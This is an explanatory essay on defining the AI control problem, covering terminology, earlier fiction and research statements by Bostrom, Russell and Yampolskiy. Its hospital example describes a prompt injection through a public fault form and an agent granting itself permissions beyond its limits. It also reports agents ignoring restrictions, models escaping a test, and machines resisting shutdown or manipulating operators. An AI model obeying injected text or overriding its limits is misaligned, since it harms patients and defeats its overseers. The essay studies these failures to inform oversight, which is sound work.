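# Defining the AI control problem, and whether safety and security are one problem or two

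## The words control, alignment, safety and security

The AI control problem is how to keep AI systems under human control, including systems more capable than people, while still benefiting from them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asked how people can stay safely in charge of "a superior form of intelligence" and still profit from it. Some writers use the phrase more loosely. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a narrow sense, staying in control of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), from a wide sense, making sure that an AI system turns out well for people.

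The problem already arises without superintelligence, in AI agents, which are programs that plan, use software tools and act with little supervision. Control over such a program means, roughly, the ability to direct, correct and stop it, though even this rough definition is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by a large group of researchers, defines control as the ability to exercise oversight over an AI system and to adjust or halt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) drops oversight from its glossary entry and defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Somebody who can switch a system off but cannot see what it is doing lacks control under the first definition but arguably has a fair amount of it under the second. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin,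 Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly still, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. It also criticises many authors who write about loss of control for never saying what control is.

The differences matter because people act on the words. Under California's Senate Bill 53, developers of the most capable AI models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Loss of control counts as an incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the hack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first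 AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A break-in that injures nobody does not meet the injury condition, no matter how much control the developer has lost over its models. OpenAI had opposed the law. After the hack, the company asked the state to toughen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

A definition also settles what developers have to test for. The European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that they must assess and mitigate, including loss of control. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers still have no definition they can act on, and so may raise the alarm over events that fall short of loss of control and miss the early signs of actual loss of control. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals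 in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date". It covers a very wide range of events, and technically includes a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that clear terms would help funders decide how much to spend on accidents and how much on attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the field based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, and includes a shared terminology among its priorities. Both are expert opinion about the effects of unclear terms. The California case is stronger evidence, because the definition used there excluded a real incident.

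### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its appointment-booking software. The agent reads requests and fault reports, edits the code, tests it and puts the new version into service. It can also change bookings when a repair requires it. The hospital's IT staff have given the agent certain permissions and told it not to change them. But the permissions are stored in a file inside the software the agent maintains, so only that instruction stops the agent from changing them.

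In version (a), a member of staff asks the agent to clear the bookings of a clinic that has closed, meaning only the past ones. The agent deletes all of them, including three hundred future appointments that another clinic had taken over. A new colleague might have made the same mistake. Chin and colleagues mention a real case of roughly this kind, in which AI agents working on code at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, inadvertently shut systems down and disrupted communications around the world.

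In version (b), the request comes from an outsider. Anyone can report a fault with the booking page through a public form, and somebody sends in a report with an instruction below the complaint to delete the clinic's bookings. The agent takes the instruction for a genuine one and deletes the same three hundred appointments. This attack is called prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is particularly hard to defend against because the instruction arrives in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

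In version (c), nobody loses an appointment. Staff ask the agent to fix a fault that double-books patients. The fix requires changing the doctors' rota, which the agent is allowed to read but not edit. The agent opens the permissions file, gives itself permission to edit the rota, makes the change and correctly reports that the fault is gone. Stix and colleagues recommend that operators give an AI system only the permissions its task requires, an old rule of computer security called least privilege. The hospital had tried to follow this rule, but the agent was able to change its own permissions.

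### Control and alignment

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Misalignment is the pursuit of unintended goals. Control concerns what people can do to a system, whereas alignment concerns what the system tends to do when left alone.

According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the literature defines alignment in many ways, some of them incompatible. A common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice researchers work with behaviour alone and call an AI aligned if it behaves as intended. In version (a), if the agent was trying to do what the woman asked, it may be aligned but mistaken under a definition based on goals, yet it is misaligned under one based on behaviour, because nobody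 intended the deletion.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and they hold that this is "sufficient but not necessary for control". It is sufficient, presumably, because developers normally intend to be able to correct and stop what they build, and a system that pursued their intentions would let them. It is not necessary because safety measures might hold a misaligned system in check. The hospital could move the permissions file to a machine the agent cannot reach, and require a human signature for every change. The agent's attempt in version (c) would then fail, whatever the agent was inclined to do. Uuk and colleagues caution that the measures a system needs depend on how capable it is, and that researchers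 dispute whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable one.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, appear to deny that alignment is sufficient. They define controllability as a system's ability to be reliably interrupted, overridden, redirected and constrained by explicit signals while it runs, and to stay useful without them. They argue that aligned behaviour does not guarantee this. They gave agents 900 high-risk tasks, each with a stated restriction, and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 continued with the forbidden course of action in 63 per cent of them. Two sets of safety add-ons reduced this only to 58 and 59 per cent.

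Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of "aligned". Uuk and colleagues mean a system that robustly pursues its developers' intentions, which may not exist yet. Li and colleagues tested a commercial model after ordinary alignment training, on tasks they had generated partly with known techniques for tricking models. A model that ignores an explicit restriction is presumably not doing what its developers intended. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on alignment training for control, but it doesn't refute the claim about a truly aligned system.

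Alignment with one party can also reduce another party's control. Suppose the company that built the hospital's agent trained it to refuse mass deletions, and the hospital later has a lawful reason to want one. The agent refuses, as its developer intended, and the hospital, which is the user, cannot make it comply. Uuk and colleagues say more generally that developer-alignment may reduce the user's control.

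### Safety and security

An aligned system can still be unsafe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises the habit of treating an AI system as safe because it does what its builders intended. An agent that packs a hospital's schedule as tightly as the managers asked, leaving no room for emergencies, does what they intended but is dangerous.

In ordinary use, safety is about accidents and security is about attacks. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience to intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. In their medical examples, an AI that misclassifies an X-ray because of a flaw in the image has a safety problem. An attacker who corrupts the training data to skew diagnoses, or who steals patient records, creates a security problem.

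They also explain that the two call for different tools, because a defence that works well against chance can fail completely against somebody who is trying to beat it. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message. If she is worried about noise on the line, she can attach a checksum, a number that she computes from the message. Bob computes it again from what he receives, and if the numbers differ, noise has corrupted what she sent. The checksum is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against forgery, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key, which Bob has and the forger does not.

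By this distinction, version (a) is a safety failure and version (b) is a security failure, though the hospital loses the same appointments in both. Version (c) looks like a safety failure because no outsider is involved, but it also looks like a security failure because the agent got past a barrier much as an intruder would have.

Some authors use "safety" for both. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", so version (b) is also a safety failure by that definition. The word therefore has a narrow sense, freedom from unintended harm, and a broad one, freedom from serious loss whatever the cause. A hospital that asks its supplier for a "safety assessment" should check which sense the supplier means.

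Safety engineers look for hazards, which are states of a system that, in bad enough conditions, lead to a loss. One hazard is that the agent can delete live bookings while the last backup is a week old. Security engineers look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. An adversary is an agent that deliberately searches for such weaknesses and uses them. The public fault form is a vulnerability because a stranger can use it to send the agent instructions.

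### The decisions a definition has to make

Anyone who defines control, or the loss of it, answers five questions, knowingly or not.

1. Who is in control? Chin and colleagues point out that one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Uuk and colleagues choose the developer's point of view. In the hospital the candidates include the company that built the agent, the IT staff, the doctors and the patients, and after version (a) the company might truthfully report that its model is under control.

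2. In control of what? The obvious answer is the AI system. Chin and colleagues care more about whether people can still get what they want. After version (b) the staff can switch the agent off in seconds, and they still cannot run Monday's clinic.

3. To what degree? Control can fail at a low level and survive at a higher one. In version (c) the IT staff no longer decide what the agent may touch, but they can still shut it down. A definition has to say how much of this is enough, and how reliably the off switch has to work.

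4. When is control lost? For *The Missing Boundary* (2026), it is lost when an agent takes an action that its operator has not authorised, the action has an observable effect and no safeguard stops it. Version (c) qualifies, although the patients are better off. None of the three versions would qualify if regaining control had to be extremely costly or impossible. Authors also differ, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records, on whether losing control is a harm in itself or only a possible cause of harm. There is also the matter of how it happens. Loss of control is active when an AI system undermines human control, and passive when people stop exercising it, as the IT staff would if they took to approving the agent's changes unread.

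5. Does the definition assume an adversary? If it doesn't, the hospital can test its agent with the muddled requests that tired staff really send. If it does, somebody has to sit down and try to trick the agent, and version (b) becomes something to expect. The definition must then also say whether the agent itself can be the adversary. If it can, the staff in version (c) have to check the permissions file for themselves, because the agent's report that all is well no longer counts for much.

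## The control of machines in earlier technology writing and fiction

People were arguing about who controls machines long before computers existed. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by a sheep farmer named Samuel Butler, who thought people were already losing control. Butler later worked the idea into a novel, *Erewhon* (1872). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry back to it.

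The older writers disagree about how control fails. In some stories the servant rebels, and in others it causes harm by doing exactly what its master said. Butler thought machines would come to dominate people because people couldn't do without them. Isaac Asimov wrote many stories in which built-in rules meant to prevent such failures don't fully work.

### Servants that rebel

The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) hardly serves anyone, though it is the usual example of a rebellious servant. Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds a living being from parts of corpses and runs away in fright when it opens its eyes. He never gives it an order. Everyone the creature approaches drives it off, so it returns to Victor and asks him to make it a companion, promising to live with her in South America. Victor begins the work but tears the companion to pieces because he fears the pair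 might have children who threaten mankind. The creature tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master," and later kills his friend and his bride.

Victor loses nearly everyone he loves. But if control means the ability to direct, correct and stop something, he arguably doesn't lose control of the creature, because he abandoned it before he had any.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) fits the label better. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, roughly "forced labour" (Nyholm et al., 2023, *Social Robots and Society*). In the play, a factory sells artificial workers to every country, and governments arm them as soldiers. The manager's wife feels sorry for them and persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like people. The company keeps selling robots because orders keep coming in. Several people have a chance to stop this before the robots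 organise and kill everybody except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

Picturing the machine as a servant also raises a moral problem. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person is uncomfortably close to wanting complete control over a person, and may be bad in itself. Nyholm does not have this worry about ordinary tools. So it is better to define control without assuming that more of it is always good.

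### Servants that obey too literally

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a holy word brings to life. In a version Jacob Grimm printed in 1808, the word on the golem's forehead is *emet*, "truth". Rubbing out the first letter leaves *met*, "dead", and turns the figure back into clay. One owner lets his golem grow so tall that he can no longer reach the letter, so he orders it to pull off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down. The clay falls and crushes him, even though the golem had obeyed him throughout and erasing the letter worked as intended. In a later tale, set in Prague, the rabbi's wife sends the golem to fetch water, and it keeps fetching water until the house floods.

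Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797) has the same flood. The apprentice puts a spell on a broom to make it carry water, then can't remember the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves carry water. The sorcerer comes home and stops them with a sentence. The sorcerer always knew how to stop the broom, but the apprentice, who needed to stop it, didn't, which is why a definition of control has to say who is in control. The hospital agent that cleared a closed clinic's bookings, including future ones, is a similar case.

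In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), the bleakest of these stories, machines called humanoids arrive in a town and offer free service. Their single directive, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". To prevent harm, the humanoids stop people from driving, using sharp tools or doing anything else that might hurt them, and they operate on the brains of those who resist. Nobody is harmed in any sense the humanoids recognise, but people lose the power to decide how to live.

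The machines' inventor can't change their directive because he protected them against human tampering, so that nobody could turn them to war. That sensible defence against misuse has made a badly worded instruction permanent. A modern engineer would recognise this conflict between security and safety.

### Machines that people cannot do without

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* applies the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had. Their usefulness to people played the role of natural selection, and people kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would one day be to machines what intellect is to us. Meanwhile, more people every day spent their lives tending machines. In Butler's account, people would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to people, without a rebellion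 or a mistake.

He thought this might not be so bad. Machines would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build their young, and people would probably be "better off" domesticated than wild. The tone is playful (one passage describes a fertile union between two steam engines), so it is hard to know how much of this he meant. Still, he recognizes that people can lose their supremacy over machines without suffering for it in any other way. Someone who thinks that this would still be terrible must think that control matters for its own sake.

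Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, the objection proves that "the mischief is already done". By this very strict test, people have lost control of machines once they can't give them all up. Every steam engine in 1863 had a valve that would stop it, but people couldn't stop all of them and carry on living as they did. People couldn't give up farming either, yet few would say that farming has taken control of mankind. Loss of control therefore seems to require more than dependence, perhaps that the thing people depend on has aims of its own, or that nobody can steer it any more.

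Machines also depend on people. Butler wrote that until machines can reproduce, they are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". In Shelley's novel, Victor destroys the creature's companion so that the two cannot have children. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots win their war but then find that the only copy of the recipe for making robots has been burned. Gruetzemacher's plan for an escaped AI system relies on a similar dependence, with responders cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power that the system needs to survive.

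In *Erewhon*, Butler imagines a country that took the advice in his letter. A professor there publishes the argument, and another writer replies that machines are only extra limbs, so a spade lengthens a man's arm rather than competing with him. The professor persuades more people, and after a civil war over the argument, the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. The Machine does not try to rule them. Each engineer knows one part of it, nobody understands the whole, and people tend it, in Forster's phrase, with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When the music begins to go wrong, listeners complain to a committee, which refers them to the Mending Apparatus, but that is breaking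 down too. Then everything stops and they die. Over generations, without ever deciding to, people have lost the skill to live without the Machine and the knowledge to repair it, which modern writers would call passive loss of control.

People can also give up control knowingly. A 1966 passage by a writer called Cade, which lukeprog quotes at length, describes a government that owns a superhumanly intelligent machine. If the government restricts what the machine knows, the machine gives bad advice. If it doesn't, it has in effect handed the country over to the machine's judgement. A country that refuses to do this will be dominated by rivals that accept. Unlike Forster's complacent people, Cade's governments could be vigilant and still lose control.

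### Control by built-in rules

Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and gave his own robots three laws, which he first set out in full in *Runaround* (1942). A robot must not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey people unless this would break the first law. And it must protect itself unless this would break either of the first two.

Asimov's stories are mostly about how the laws go wrong, though people sometimes cite the laws as though he had offered them as a solution. In *Runaround*, two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order casually, so it carries little weight. The robot was expensive, so its makers have strengthened the third law, which makes it protect itself. There is danger near the selenium pool, and the robot circles the pool at the distance where the weak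 order and the strong drive for self-protection cancel out. One of the men gets it back by walking out into the deadly heat, so that the first law overrides the other two.

In *Little Lost Robot* (1947), researchers work near radiation, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The makers solve this by removing the part of the first law that forbids a robot to stand by while a human comes to harm. An irritated man then tells one of the modified robots to get lost. It hides among 62 robots that look just like it and works hard to defeat every test meant to identify it. The robot is obeying an order while deliberately resisting the people trying to regain control, so the story is hard to classify as either literal obedience or rebellion.

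*The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective novel, adds an attacker. A robot can't knowingly poison anyone, so the poisoner divides the job between two robots. One puts a substance in a drink without knowing who will get it, and the other serves the drink without knowing what is in it. Both robots keep the law, but a man is poisoned and barely survives. This is a security failure in the sense of the previous section. Very few of the older stories contain one (nobody tricks the sorcerer's broom, for example).

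In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the machines that run the world's economy work as intended. They have concluded that harm to themselves would harm humanity, so they quietly reduce their political opponents' influence. A politician protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, answers that it never had one, because it was always subject to economic and social forces that nobody understood. Her reply raises a problem for definitions based on "loss of control", which assume that humanity had control in the first place.

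### Turing, Wiener and Good

The first computer scientists knew these stories and argued from them. Alan Turing did so in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, therefore, we should expect them "to take control", as Butler describes in *Erewhon*. Gruetzemacher points out that the machines in *Erewhon* never take control. Turing didn't explain further how machines would take control or what that would consist of.

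In another broadcast that year, Turing said that even if we kept the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting their power when it mattered, we should still "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Wilks (2019) opens *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* with this passage, and Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, criticises it for relying on an off switch that a superintelligent machine would find a way to disable. The criticism seems a little unfair, because Turing wrote "even if", and his point was that a working switch wouldn't spare us the humiliation of no longer being the cleverest species. A definition of control can leave out this loss of standing.

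The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, examined how control works in much more depth. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common reassurance that computers only ever follow their programs unless they break down, a remark Good (1962) recalled people often making at computing conferences. Wiener's example was an IBM program for playing checkers (draughts) that stopped from time to time to work out which strategy would have won more of its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer with moves nobody had put into it.

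Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that a machine might finish its task long before anybody understood what it was doing, when criticism would be useless. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because he can't sense where his limbs are. Somebody with a hand on the off switch but no timely information about the machine is in the same position. This is a good argument for counting oversight as part of control, which only the first of the two *International AI Safety Report* definitions does.

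Wiener used the Sorcerer's Apprentice to show that people may learn too late that they need to stop a machine, or how to stop it. If the boy had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity may likewise bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games, since nobody can let it practise on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Russell uses King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, to illustrate the same mismatch between a stated goal and what people want.

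Wiener drew from these cases the warning that writers on AI now quote most. If we use a machine whose operation we can't interfere with, we "had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. Russell and Nyholm both quote the sentence without its middle, where Wiener explains that we can't interfere because the action is so "fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to step in before it is over. The full warning therefore applies only to machines whose actions are too fast or irrevocable to correct, and slowing the machine down is one way to meet it. The shortened version makes getting the purpose right sound like the only way.

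Wiener had a second worry, which doesn't fit easily with the first. We want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help us, and also subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". Wiener thought that clever Greek slaves must often have run the lives of their duller Roman masters. More careful instructions help with the bottle factory, which is dangerous because it does just what its owner said, but not with the Greek slave, who is dangerous because his master has every reason to take his advice.

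In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that people would never have to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

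According to Gizmodo, people who quote the passage almost always leave out that condition and Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Leaving them out changes the passage's meaning. Good wanted the machine built, whereas Butler had called for a halt. But Good's condition is peculiar, because it makes control depend on the machine's cooperation. A machine that wasn't docile would have no reason to tell us how to restrain it, or to tell us correctly. In the previous section's terms, the machine would have to be aligned before anyone could control it. Good added that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction, a remark that flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints with the passage.

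By 1970 Good had also explained why he didn't trust the off switch, in a passage that lukeprog quotes in full. The machine could recommend who should operate it and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Its early steps are all advice that somebody accepts, so it gains power much as Wiener's Greek slave did. Good concluded that we have to keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as we should with politicians.

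### Technology that nobody steers

The political theorist Langdon Winner described a loss of control that involves no intelligent machine. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he asked why so many people feel that technology is out of control when engineers can usually operate any given piece of it quite well. His answer was that large technical systems such as power grids and railways need steady demand, trained staff and favorable laws, and societies gradually adjust their aims to supply them. He called this fitting of ends to available means "reverse adaptation". On this account, citizens lose the ability to choose what the whole system is for, but no machine gains that ability, and the managers may not have it either.

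Winner ends with *Frankenstein*, which he reads as a story about neglect. In his view, Victor fails because he makes something powerful and then takes no interest in how it will live among people. This reading is closer to the novel than the popular picture of a monster in revolt, and it places the failure of control at the beginning, when Victor could still have done something about it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British Royal Commission that studied the motor car in its first years and concluded that the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. More research might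 not have helped much, because congested cities and suburbs without shops didn't exist yet.

Collingridge therefore advised decision-makers not to rely heavily on prediction, and to prefer technologies that they can still correct easily after finding out that they were wrong. Control then depends partly on how hard it is to change course, and the difficulty grows over time even if the machine stays the same. A hospital that could drop its booking agent in an afternoon during the first month may find three years later that nobody on the staff remembers how to run the bookings without it.

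### Whether fiction misleads

Russell complains that novels and films have turned a reasonable unease into scenarios of "spontaneously evil machine consciousness", which he considers extremely unlikely and, as a technical problem, impossible to work on. If he is right, people who learned about AI from fiction will be afraid of the wrong thing. The works discussed above don't fit his description, however. Only *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* are about revolt, and in neither is it spontaneous. Frankenstein abandons his creature, and the factory in *R.U.R.* arms its robot workers, alters them and goes on selling them. But these are works that interest people who write about control, so they don't tell us much about what most people have read or watched.

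Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will fulfil their desires but fear that they will then have no use for one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the AI will turn on them. Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear. Revolt is one of the four fears, but the scheme doesn't show how often each one appears.

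Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then tested the eight ideas in *Scary Robots* (2019), using an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI answered questions about eight short statements. The table gives the percentages who had heard each idea before, were concerned about it (1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited), and thought it likely (8 to 10 on a similar scale).

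| Statement, shortened | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55 | 51 | 35 |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53 | 13 | 48 |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 30 |
| AI strengthens our military with smarter weapons | 30 | 34 | 42 |
| We come to prefer AI to human company | 20 | 51 | 18 |
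| AI medicine lets us live for ever | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16 | 30 | 18 |
| We become more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 12 |

More people had heard the statement about over-reliance than the one about powerful computers, and more were concerned about it. That counts somewhat against Russell's complaint, since Butler and Forster wrote about over-reliance, but the wording of the statements makes it hard to say how much. Cave and colleagues admit that they muddled the over-reliance statement, which they had meant to be mainly about jobs. The statement they label "uprising" is only that computers might become "more powerful than us", and Butler would have agreed with that without expecting an uprising.

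The survey also gives little evidence of where people get their ideas. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI, and every specific work they named was a film or television series, such as *The Terminator*. The figures predate today's chatbots. A later and larger UK survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), asked 3,513 people about eight uses of AI, but not about stories of this kind.

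Nearly 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, a result that would have interested Winner. Some thought that nobody could ("that shit's out of the bottle now"), while others thought that companies or the government would decide without asking them. These people felt that they had no control over AI for reasons unrelated to the machines themselves.

Russell's complaint applies most strongly to films, but even in films the machines usually have a reason to revolt. Wilks calls HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "malign", but in Arthur C. Clarke's novel HAL's orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew conflict with its basic design to report the truth. It starts making errors, and it kills when the crew plan to disconnect it. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military computer attacks after its operators, alarmed at how fast it is learning,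 try to switch it off. Russell argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead". The films add hatred or panic, which his argument doesn't require, but they are right to show conflict over switching the machine off. Gruetzemacher cites recent experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown, and thinks that loss of control is no longer just "a science fiction trope".

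## Stating the control problem: the main research definitions

Most research definitions of the control problem build on a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Agar's *Don't worry about superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's wording, "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy have since stated the problem differently. The three versions sound alike but differ on whose problem it is and what would solve it.

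### Three statements of the problem

Bostrom borrows the principal-agent problem from economics, in which an employer (the principal) relies on an employee (the agent) who may want different things. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, Bostrom sees one such problem between a sponsor and the developers it pays, and another between the developers and the machine they build. Only the second is new. An employer can watch a new employee during probation, but Bostrom thinks developers can't rely on this, because a clever enough machine could behave well until nobody was able to stop it.

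Bostrom sorts the remaining methods into two families. Capability control limits what the machine can do. Developers might seal it off from the outside world, arrange rewards so that it benefits from cooperating, limit its information, or set tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut the machine down if it crosses a set limit. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6*, explains that these methods should work whatever the machine's motives are. Motivation selection shapes those motives so that the machine wouldn't do harm even if it could.

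*Superintelligence 13* warns that capability control may only delay the problem, since somebody less careful can build a machine without the restraints. It also quotes two people who doubt that the problem is so hard. Brian Clegg, a reviewer of the book, suggests shutting down the power station if necessary. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expects engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions people dislike, and finds it highly improbable that they would build one nobody could alter. But they might build one by accident. In version (c) of the hospital example, the booking agent can change its own permissions because somebody left the file in the wrong place, not because anybody decided it should.

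Russell asks how to make sure that systems "with an arbitrarily high degree of intelligence remain strictly under human control". This version doesn't mention a project or a sponsor, and "arbitrarily high" rules out any method that works only while people can outthink the machine. Russell's question is motivated by what he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, who became more intelligent than gorillas. The survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide, though hardly anyone wishes them harm. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" among machines much more intelligent than they are.

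Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the problem as retaining power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves, which looks hopeless. He says most AI researchers would understand power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Two parties can both have this power only if their objectives are compatible. If their objectives conflict, the more intelligent party will presumably win. So it makes sense that Russell looks for the fault in the objectives people give machines rather than in the machines' intelligence.

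In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people define a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. The danger is that the objective may be wrong, as it was for King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat or drink. In Ovid's version, the god relents and Midas washes the gift off in a river. Russell remarks that when a genie grants three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two. He doesn't expect a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to allow people to undo their mistake. It would acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because both help to achieve the objective.

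Russell's remedy is a machine whose only aim is to realise human preferences, but which starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from what people do. A person who reaches for the off switch gives the machine evidence that it is about to do something people don't want, so it has a reason to let them press it. Russell says this reason comes directly from the machine's uncertainty. A machine that became certain, rightly or wrongly, would therefore seem to lose the reason, though Russell thinks a machine may never become completely certain.

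Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares this approach with the principal-agent problem and finds one key difference, which is that a robot, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own. This describes the robot Russell wants people to build. If it were already true of AI systems, Bostrom's problem would be much easier. To build such a robot, designers would have to make sure it had no aims of its own, which is hard while they know so little about the goals of today's systems.

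In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy starts from nearly forty definitions by other people, some of control and others of friendly AI, AI safety or alignment. Most describe what the AI should be like, for example that it won't want to do bad things. Yampolskiy defines the problem in terms of humanity's position, asking how humanity can stay safely in control of a superior intelligence and still benefit from it. A solution therefore has to provide control, safety and benefit together.

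Yampolskiy thinks control and safety conflict. People in control of an AI can give it contradictory or malevolent orders, and if the AI makes the decisions instead, people aren't in control. He argues that the control problem can't be solved. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control weaker systems.

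That reasoning works well in cryptography, where a code that defeats the best attacker also defeats weaker ones. It's less convincing for a hospital, which needs something it can afford this year. We also can't infer much about easier cases from failure in the worst one. Yampolskiy himself accepts that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

### Where the statements differ

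| | Bostrom | Russell | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it assume superintelligence? | Yes | It covers any level of intelligence, however high | Yes, one that improves itself |
| Who should be in control? | The project that builds the machine | Humans | Humanity |
| Is benefit part of the problem? | Only by implication | Not in the statement, but central to the remedy | Yes |
| What would a solution look like? | A machine that can't do harm or doesn't want to | A machine that serves human preferences and defers to people while it is unsure of them | People stay in charge, safely, without literal obedience |

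Russell's diagnosis applies to systems that already exist, and his example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is usually to get more clicks, and Russell argues that it learns to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more predictable. Nobody would call this software superintelligent, so someone who adopts Bostrom's or Yampolskiy's statement needs a different name for this sort of failure, and for everything that goes wrong in the hospital.

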